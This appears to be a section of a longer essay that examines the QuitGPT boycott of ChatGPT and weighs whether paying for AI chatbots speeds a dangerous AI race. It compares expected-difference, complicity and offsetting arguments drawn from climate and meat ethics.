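In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the nonprofit Psst.org, the organisers said they would end the boycott only after OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds. They also wanted OpenAI to refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They added that they were "not an anti-AI movement".

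OpenAI could meet all these demands and still train new models as fast as before. The demand about political money is the most relevant to the race. QuitGPT says OpenAI is the top spender behind a fund of more than $125 million that attacks politicians who want to regulate AI. If a boycott ended that spending, legislators might find it easier to slow the race.

The campaign's claimed support grew quickly. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* gave an early figure of 17,000 people who had said on the website that they had cancelled or would cancel. By 2 March, the campaign was claiming 1.5 million, according to Farrant. The claim soon rose to 2.5 million, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, and to four million in June, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*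 (2026).

The total grew partly because the organisers changed what they counted. The figures in the millions included people who had shared the boycott on social media, and by June the organisers were also using app usage data. They told Psst.org that the total was 4.5 million but estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations. By their own account, fewer than one in twenty of the people they counted had cancelled because of the campaign. Psst.org had not verified either figure, and its introduction to the interview wrongly describes all four million as cancellations.

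The organisers also claimed that the cancellations had reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscriptions bring in $48 million a year, which is less than 0.4% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The loss would reach $1.5 billion only if investors valued each dollar of that annual revenue at $31. At the $19 they paid per dollar of Anthropic's revenue, the loss would be about $900 million. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so there was no market price to check either number against.

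### What happened to ChatGPT

Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often on 28 February as on the day before, according to figures from the app-data firm Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). The organisers told Psst.org that uninstalls had risen by almost 600%, about twice the increase Lee reports for that day. The number of Americans using the app fell by 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but was still only 2% lower than a week earlier. These figures don't show how many people stopped paying, because deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription.

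Card payments are better evidence. The analysis firm Indagari examined purchases by about 28 million US consumers for TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s Claude popularity with paying consumers is skyrocketing* (2026). Claude was gaining paying subscribers in record numbers, but OpenAI was still adding them rapidly. TechCrunch also attributes Claude's growth to new work tools and to Super Bowl advertisements that mocked ChatGPT for introducing ads.

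The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that the number of consumers paying for Claude grew by roughly 75% between January and mid-May. ChatGPT fell below 50% market share for the first time in March, but passed one billion monthly users in May. A product can lose market share while gaining users if the market grows faster.

YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses emailed receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of the 40,857 who weren't also paying for Claude at the start were still ChatGPT subscribers, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who were paying for both. Those who dropped one of the two were about five times as likely to keep Claude as ChatGPT. People seem to leave more readily when they already have an alternative. But some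 subscribers leave in any six-month period, and without a comparison from before the boycott we can't tell how many left in protest.

OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Insiders attributed this to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 and to customers not spending more. Nobody in Landymore's account mentions a boycott, and revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, well after the protest began.

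The boycott may have had more influence on the Pentagon contract. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* quotes Sam Altman admitting that "we shouldn't have rushed" the announcement. He also planned to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, which would partly meet one of QuitGPT's demands. The organisers think pressure from employees mattered too, so the boycott was at most one cause among several.

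### When boycotts have moved companies

In the Irish Examiner article *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, the historian Rutger Bregman urges Europeans to join QuitGPT. He argues that the most effective boycotts are narrow and easy, with one clear target and good alternatives. His examples are the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955, the Nestlé boycott of 1977 and the Bud Light boycott of 2023. He thinks campaigns against Facebook and Amazon failed because they asked people to give up too much, whereas cancelling ChatGPT takes ten seconds.

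The marketing professor Scott Galloway's campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, at first asked people to leave ten technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google (Fortune, 2026). QuitGPT's organisers say they were part of the reason he later narrowed it to ChatGPT.

Bregman's examples are less encouraging than they sound. About three-quarters of Montgomery's bus passengers were Black, and nearly all of them stayed away for more than a year, but segregation on the buses ended only after the Supreme Court upheld a federal court ruling against it. QuitGPT's 4.5 million supporters would be 0.5% of the more than 900 million people who, according to FOX 4, used ChatGPT each week. The Nestlé boycott lasted seven years before the company agreed to follow international rules on marketing infant formula. Bregman's list of famous successes also leaves out any narrow, easy boycotts that failed.

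The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 that had attracted national press coverage, including those that failed. Roughly a quarter won some concession. Media attention mattered more than lost sales, and companies were more likely to give in if their reputation or revenue was already falling. If this holds for AI companies, a person who signs a pledge but keeps paying could still help a little by making the campaign more newsworthy. But most boycotts never make the national press, and those probably succeed less often.

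Online anger doesn't reliably predict what people will buy. In 2020, the head of the food company Goya praised Trump, and calls for a boycott spread across social media. The marketing researchers Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya's sales rose by 22% because Trump's supporters bought more, then returned to normal within three weeks. In the terms used earlier, k was negative, because the boycott's supporters brought in more buyers than they drove away.

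Bud Light's sales, by contrast, fell by more than a quarter in the first three months of a boycott of the brand. Its drinkers could pick up another beer from the same shelf. TechRadar doubts that leaving ChatGPT is as easy for people who rely on it heavily, since a chatbot can become part of how they work.

### A boycott of the whole industry

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, proposes a much wider boycott, on grounds closer to the subscriber's fear. He wrote it in September 2026, in response to the public warning from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. Marcus argues:

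1. AI companies are knowingly doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous without public consent".
2. They have no serious plan for reducing the risks.
3. The government has no such plan either, and is too close to the industry.
4. So the public should stop using their products.

Marcus doesn't expect AI to cause human extinction, because he thinks people are too resilient and too widely spread, but he fears AI-designed pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure. He thinks current AI is dangerous because it is unreliable, not because it is too intelligent. Someone who thinks the danger comes mainly from the speed of development can accept much of this, since a race leaves less time to make systems reliable.

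He would lift the boycott once companies "get their house in order", which means building AI that people can trust to follow instructions. He would prefer government action and a deal with China, and describes a boycott as a last resort.

This condition is much harder to meet than QuitGPT's. An executive can stop political donations in a day, but nobody can make language models reliable on request, and boycotters might disagree about whether a company had succeeded. Marcus suggests making AI deterministic, so that it always responds the same way to the same input, but a deterministic program can give the same wrong answer every time. He also asks companies to pause building untrustworthy AI "or at least deploying" it. If they paused only deployment, they could keep racing in private.

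Marcus's boycott is neither narrow nor easy by Bregman's standard. KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out that people can cancel ChatGPT but can't avoid AI completely, because it already runs inside search engines, email, banking, maps and phones. But a boycott doesn't require complete avoidance. Customers can cancel the subscriptions they chose and still use a bank that relies on AI. The AI company then loses their subscription payments but keeps whatever the bank pays.

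### A slower race or a different leader

Boycotting one company can leave the industry with almost as much money as before. QuitGPT recommended smaller services such as Confer and Lumo, but also listed Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. US downloads of Claude rose by 51% on the day ChatGPT's uninstalls surged. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude had become the most downloaded app in the country.

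The $48 million a year from 200,000 subscriptions pays for about four hours of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined work. If 80% of the people who cancelled started paying the same amount to another frontier company, the industry would lose less than 50 minutes of work. Even if all 4.5 million supporters had cancelled a $20-a-month subscription and not paid another AI company, the industry would have lost less than four days of work.

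Switching also reduces the recruitment multiplier. Suppose the subscriber gives up paid chatbots altogether and has a k of 0.5, so she recruits one other person on average, directly or indirectly. If 80% of these recruits move to an equally dangerous company, her total effect is 1.2 cancellations instead of 2.

A boycott could still change who leads the race. If customers move to a more careful company, they might make the outcome safer even though total spending hardly changes. But the company they leave may cut corners on safety to catch up, as players who had fallen behind tended to do in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

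Customers could also reward a company for holding back. Anthropic gained subscribers after it gave up a Pentagon contract over limits on military use, and its rivals may have noticed. If people also moved to the first company that accepted a binding limit on how fast it develops AI, they would replace some of the business it lost by slowing down. That would be harder to organise, because most people can understand a refusal to build autonomous weapons but can't see how fast a company trains its models. A slower company's chatbot might also soon be worse than its competitors'.

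Organisers may have more effect by targeting large customers. QuitGPT's organisers say that one person at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract with OpenAI worth more than $1 million a year. If the university agreed, OpenAI would lose over $2,000 a year for each signature, more than eight times the price of the subscriber's plan. AI companies as a group would lose much less if the university then signed a similar contract with Google or Anthropic.

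## What each account tells particular customers to do

In *Using Moral Principles to Guide Decisions*, Holly Smith (2012) describes an employee, Molly, who believes she ought to carry out her job responsibilities but doesn't know that one of them is to open the safe. Smith concludes that Molly can't use her principle, because all she can derive from it is "carry out your job responsibilities". To use a principle, a person must believe that something she knows how to do has the feature the principle requires. An AI customer who accepts the principle "do whatever makes the race safest" is in Molly's position if she has no idea whether that means paying or cancelling.

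A customer also has a budget and other chatbots to choose from, so she needs more than a principle she can apply. An account is action-guiding to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. It gives a verdict on information that she can have.
2. It indicates how strong her reason to abstain is, so that she can weigh it against the cost of abstaining.
3. It ranks her alternatives, such as using a free version or paying another company.
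4. It does not condemn almost everything she does.

### How the accounts do on the tests

The information she relies on doesn't have to be correct. In another of Smith's examples, John gives his wife a card because he believes that today is their wedding anniversary, when it is next week. He has still used his principle to decide. Requiring an account to guarantee that people get the facts right would rule out almost every account.

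But Smith does require full belief. Someone who is only fairly confident that opening the safe is her job can't use the principle "do your job", though she can use "do what is very likely to be your job". By this standard, a customer who is 60% sure that her payment does harm can't use a ban on harmful payments, but she can use expected difference. Graham (2019), reviewing Smith's book *Making Morality Work*, finds the requirement too strict, because a person can surely use the principle "do the most good" to decide to press a button that has a 50% chance of doing good and otherwise does nothing. That seems right, but the button is an easy case because pressing it can't do any harm.

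In the book, Smith adds a ranked list of simpler guides for people who can't apply the true theory directly. One is to do "what is most likely to be objectively right". A simpler guide can give a different answer. Suppose a payment has a 60% chance of doing $100 of harm and a 40% chance of doing $500 of good. Cancelling is more likely to be right, but the payment has an expected net benefit of $140. Graham doubts that people who are unsure of the facts will be any surer about how to rank the guides.

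The expected difference account gives the best measure of how strong a customer's reason to cancel is. If a day's delay in AI development is worth $1 billion to the world, a year's subscription does about $840 of harm on the earlier estimate. On this account, a woman who values her chatbot at $180 a year above its price should cancel if she thinks a day's delay is worth more than about $214 million. She may have no idea whether it is worth that much, but she knows that this is what she would need to find out.

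The helping account is easier for a customer to apply, because she only has to believe that cancelling could help slow the race. But she can't tell from this how strong her reason to cancel is. A general rule is easy to follow once she has chosen it, but it usually just forbids or allows a payment, with no measure of how much paying or not paying matters.

*Against Vibes Part 2* (Bowman 2026) shows what can happen when an account ignores the size of a harm. Bowman, a computer scientist, holds that harm always outweighs pleasure, so any harmful act is wrong if a harmless alternative exists. In March 2026, Bowman argued that a subscription does no harm because investors and lenders sustain the AI industry. By the autumn, however, customers were paying nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs. If that means a subscription does even slight harm, Bowman's principle goes from permitting it to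 forbidding it, no matter how useful the chatbot is.

The complicity account does worst on the last test. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, De Fine Licht (2025) asks whether universities should restrict students' use of AI because of its energy use, exploitation of workers and threats to privacy. De Fine Licht argues that one university's policy makes no meaningful difference, because companies build their models for everyone. An argument against taking part doesn't depend on making a difference, but a university that applied it consistently could hardly operate.

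The claim that one university's licence makes no difference is hasty, because the licence could still have a small chance of crossing a threshold. The point about taking part resembles Budolfson's objection that simple appeals to complicity forbid almost every purchase. If nearly everything on the shelves is wrong to buy, the account doesn't help a shopper choose unless it also ranks the items.

### Six customers

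The table shows what the accounts imply for six people who all think that faster development is more dangerous and that AI companies do wrong by racing. It uses a value of $1 billion for a day's delay. The general rule is to pay careless developers only when there is a strong need. An open-weight model is one that its developer publishes for anyone to download and run.

| Customer | Expected difference | Helping | Complicity | General rule |
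|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber paying $20 a month | Cancel, unless the chatbot is worth $840 a year beyond its price | Some reason to cancel | Slight; cancel if there is a reasonable alternative | Cancel if the company is careless |
| User of a free version | Unclear | Some reason to stop, if use helps the company grow | Slight | Carry on |
| Employee told to use a company licence | Use it, but suggest a safer supplier | Little reason to refuse, more to speak up | Little blame | Carry on |
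| Safety researcher who relies on the tool | Keep it if it adds more than $840 a year to the value of her research | Reasons on both sides | Complicit, but perhaps justified | Carry on, because of strong need |
| Software developer spending $50,000 a year | Stop, unless the tools are worth $175,000 a year beyond their price | Some reason to stop | Greater than the subscriber's | Stop if the company is careless |
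| Person moving to another frontier company or an open-weight model | Depends on which company is safer and which is ahead | Reason to prefer the safer option | Less, if the new supplier does less wrong | Move to a careful developer |

The software developer's $50,000 pays for about 15 seconds of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined work, around 200 times as much as the subscriber's $240. The helping account and the general rule apply equally to both customers, unless helping counts for more when the payment is larger.

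Even by expected difference, the larger payment doesn't necessarily change the verdict. If a day's delay is worth $1 billion, each dollar spent does about $3.50 of harm, whoever spends it. Both customers should therefore stop if each dollar brings them less than $3.50 of benefit beyond the price. The developer has more reason to work out the answer carefully, because 200 times as much is at stake.

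The general rule exempts the free user only because it is about paying. A rule against supporting careless developers might apply to him, depending on whether his data and his addition to the user count are worth more to the developer than the computing he uses. Bowman thinks that people who use AI uncritically also give the industry power by lending credibility to its claims. On that view, a free user who tells everyone that chatbots can replace their colleagues may help a company more than a subscriber who never talks about its product.

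The accounts come closest to agreeing about the employee. Bowman sees nothing wrong with using AI when one has no choice. Most employees have some choice, but refusing could have serious consequences for them, and the AI company might still receive the full licence fee.

If the safety researcher's work is worth $100,000 a year to the world and the tool saves her one hour in forty, the extra work is worth $2,500, about three times the harm of the subscription. This depends on her research being worth at least roughly what it costs, which is hard to check for work on a danger that hasn't arrived. Her payment makes her as complicit as any other subscriber, but she has a better justification. The exception for strong need has to be narrow, though, because many customers could persuade themselves that their work is just as important.

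The accounts conflict most over whether to switch companies. Suppose the leading company is somewhat careless and its closest rival is more careful. Complicity and the general rule both favour moving to the rival. But in the 2013 model of the race, a smaller lead makes every company take less care, so expected difference might favour staying. Running an open-weight model on her own computer lets the customer avoid paying any AI company, although the model's developer may also be racing and may cite the model's popularity when raising money.

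### Offsetting in climate ethics

A customer who wants to keep her chatbot might prefer to offset the harm instead of cancelling her subscription. Philosophers have mostly discussed offsetting in connection with greenhouse gases. Broome argues that people who offset all their emissions add no gas to the atmosphere, and so harm nobody and do no injustice. Offsetting emissions is also cheap. Stefánsson's *Should I offset or should I do more good?* cites an estimate that the average American's lifetime emissions of 1,200 tonnes can be offset for $6,000, or about 20 cents a day.

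In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity defend some offsetting with an example. Meg's motorboat releases a toxin into a river, endangering a town downstream, but while she is out she runs a machine that extracts the same amount from the same river. The townspeople face no more risk than if she had stayed at home. Greg releases the same toxin but runs his extractor in a different river. He has made one town safer and another more dangerous, and it isn't clear how he could justify this to the people he has endangered.

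Stefánsson thinks that people who offset their emissions are more like Greg. Because the weather is chaotic, emitting gas in one place and removing it in another will change where storms strike. The emissions will probably harm different people from those the offset saves. Barry and Cullity reply that this is like shaking a bag of numbered balls before someone draws one to decide who will suffer a harm. Shaking the bag probably changes who suffers, but it doesn't raise anyone's chance of suffering.

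They accept that offsets often work later than the emissions they are meant to cancel. But if the gas stays in the air for more than 1,000 years and the offset comes a year late, only about a thousandth of the harm remains. On one of Broome's estimates, a lifetime's emissions shorten other people's lives by six months in total, so offsetting them a year late would leave a loss of about four hours.

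The objection about different victims is weaker for AI. If the danger is that AI will kill everyone, a faster race endangers the same people that safety research protects. A donation that lowered the risk by as much as a subscription raised it would leave everyone's risk unchanged, as Meg's extractor does.

It is hard to know how much to give to offset a subscription. Meg can measure the toxin, whereas the donor who estimated the offset for each dollar of subscription got a median of 6 cents and a mean of 87 cents. Delay is also a bigger problem than with carbon offsets, because research that finishes after a dangerous system arrives may be useless.

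The subscriber could instead pay a friend $20 a month to cancel his subscription while she keeps hers. Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* discusses a similar case, in which a man pays his neighbour Ned $100 to call off a polluting boat trip, then takes one himself. Barry and Cullity think that preventing Ned's wrong doesn't entitle the man to commit the same one. Berkey agrees if there is no extractor available to offset the pollution. In that case nobody may go boating, and the man is using Ned's bad intentions to gain a permission he would otherwise lack. But if the man could have run an extractor for the same $100, he could have gone boating permissibly without Ned, and paying Ned instead seems no worse. On Berkey's view, paying the friend is therefore easier to defend if the subscriber could have offset her own subscription by donating.

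### Whether offsetting licenses wrongdoing

John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, compare the person who flies and offsets with Marvin, who enjoys arson. Marvin burns down a house with a family of six inside, then gives enough money to a fire-safety charity to prevent at least as many deaths. He has plainly done wrong. John and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts milder offsets of this kind will find it hard to exclude his:

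1. Suppose that helping some people can offset at least one wrong done to others.
2. If a donation can offset a wrong, then some donation can offset a very slightly worse wrong.
3. Wrongs form a smooth series, from the trivial to the most serious.
4. So some donation could offset any wrong, including Marvin's.

This resembles the sorites paradox about the heap, whose conclusion many people reject even though they can't say which step is wrong. A defender of offsetting could also deny that the series is smooth. Marvin deliberately burns particular people to death, whereas the subscriber adds a tiny risk to everyone's life as a side effect of getting help with her work.

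John and colleagues answer the appeal to risk with the case of Carolina, a mercenary who fires bullets into the air so that they will come down on a crowd of civilians. She then has second thoughts and throws the crowd her bulletproof vest. Each civilian is now as likely to survive as before she fired, but she has still acted wrongly. The case is a good reason to doubt that restoring everyone's chances always excuses the act that lowered them. It counts less against the subscriber, who, unlike Carolina, is not trying to kill anyone.

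The comparison with meat is closer to the subscriber's case. Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* describes Jeff, a former vegetarian who calculates that a year of eating meat does as much harm to animals as a $200 donation to animal charities would prevent. He now eats meat and gives an extra $200 a year. In *Can we offset immorality?*, Askell (2016) expects critics to object that people who offset could do the good without doing the harm. Jeff, for example, could give the $200 and stay vegetarian. One reader who commented on *The case for offsetting meat consumption* worried that selling offsets would make eating meat seem trivial.

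Whether Jeff does wrong according to expected difference depends on which alternative we compare with eating meat and donating. He could do better by abstaining from meat and donating. But if he would donate nothing extra as a vegetarian, eating meat and donating leaves animals no worse off than if he were one. Foerster notes that some consequentialists use the first comparison and some the second. The second is more generous to the subscriber, but she can't use it if she would have donated anyway. She also has to be honest about why she wouldn't donate without the subscription, since nothing prevents her from doing so.

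Under the helping account, a donation is another way to help make the race safer, but it doesn't remove her reason to cancel. General rules might allow offsetting. Foerster suggests that more people might follow a rule that permits it than a stricter one, and so do more good overall. If 10 million subscribers each gave 87 cents for every dollar they paid, they would raise about $2.1 billion a year, more than 20 times the spending by AI safety groups assumed in the donor's estimate. If they all cancelled instead, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose revenue equal to about 2% of their combined spending. The offsetting rule could easily do more to reduce the danger if safety groups could use that much money well.

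Of these accounts, complicity leaves the least room for offsetting. A getaway driver who gives his share to victims of other robberies is still complicit in the one he drove for. Likewise, the subscriber's donation doesn't take her money back from the company or change what she knew when she paid. Baras (2022) makes a related argument in *Carbon Offsetting*, that people should offset their emissions but that avoiding them is morally better because the net result isn't all that matters.

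A donation can still reduce how much blame she deserves. Foerster thinks this depends on her motive. If Jeff gives only to keep his moral record clean, he earns little credit, but he earns more if he also cares about the animals. John and colleagues add that people who are complicit in a harm have a duty to show they oppose it. This duty favours giving to AI safety over an unrelated cause, even though the gift doesn't make the payment innocent.

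### Abstaining, donating and campaigning at the same cost

If the aim is to do good, there may be no reason to match the donation to the harm. Stefánsson calculates that spending $6,000 on carbon offsets saves between six months and seven years of life in total. Giving the same money to a malaria charity can be expected to save one or two lives, mostly of young children with more than 57 years ahead of them. Stefánsson therefore thinks that people who have emitted greenhouse gases have a stronger reason to give to the malaria charity. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) replies that offsetting can satisfy some of the duties we owe to the particular people our emissions put at risk, and that this gives us a stronger reason to offset.

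The subscriber can compare cancelling with donating in the same way. The chatbot is worth $180 a year more to her than its price, so cancelling would leave her as badly off as keeping it and giving $180 to AI safety. At 87 cents per dollar, cancelling does as much good as a $209 donation, which is slightly better than giving the $180. At 6 cents per dollar, cancelling does only as much good as a donation of about $14, so giving the $180 does 12 times as much good.

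The higher figure is the right one for expected difference, and on that figure her decision depends mostly on how much she would miss the chatbot. If it were worth only $20 a year to her beyond its price, cancelling would do ten times as much good as a donation that cost her the same, but if it were worth $2,000, such a donation would do almost ten times as much good as cancelling.

Foerster recommends this kind of comparison to anyone who won't do everything morality requires. People will only sacrifice so much, so they should start with whatever does the most good for the effort and work down the list until they reach their limit. Foerster calls this moral triaging. Unlike offsetting, it doesn't remove the duties they neglect. If the subscriber ought both to donate and to cancel, she may sensibly donate first, but she still ought to cancel.

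Campaigning could rank above either for her. If she values her time at $30 an hour, $180 is worth six hours of it. Suppose she spends those hours trying to persuade her employer to drop a $50,000 AI contract and has a 5% chance of succeeding. The AI company's expected loss is $2,500, about ten times what it would lose if she cancelled her own subscription, though less money leaves the race if her employer then pays a rival.

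Bowman has chosen much the same priorities, giving talks and trying to restrict AI at the University of British Columbia, with mixed results. De Fine Licht wants universities to buy licensed tools and teach students to use them responsibly. A campaigner who followed that advice might increase what her university pays AI companies, so she would also need to ask it to choose careful suppliers.

Bowman also largely refuses to pay for AI, apart from $10 spent on experiments, but doubts that refusing has any direct effect. A subscriber who campaigns can keep paying without being inconsistent. But if she tells her employer that the company is too dangerous to fund, someone will probably ask why she pays it $20 a month herself.
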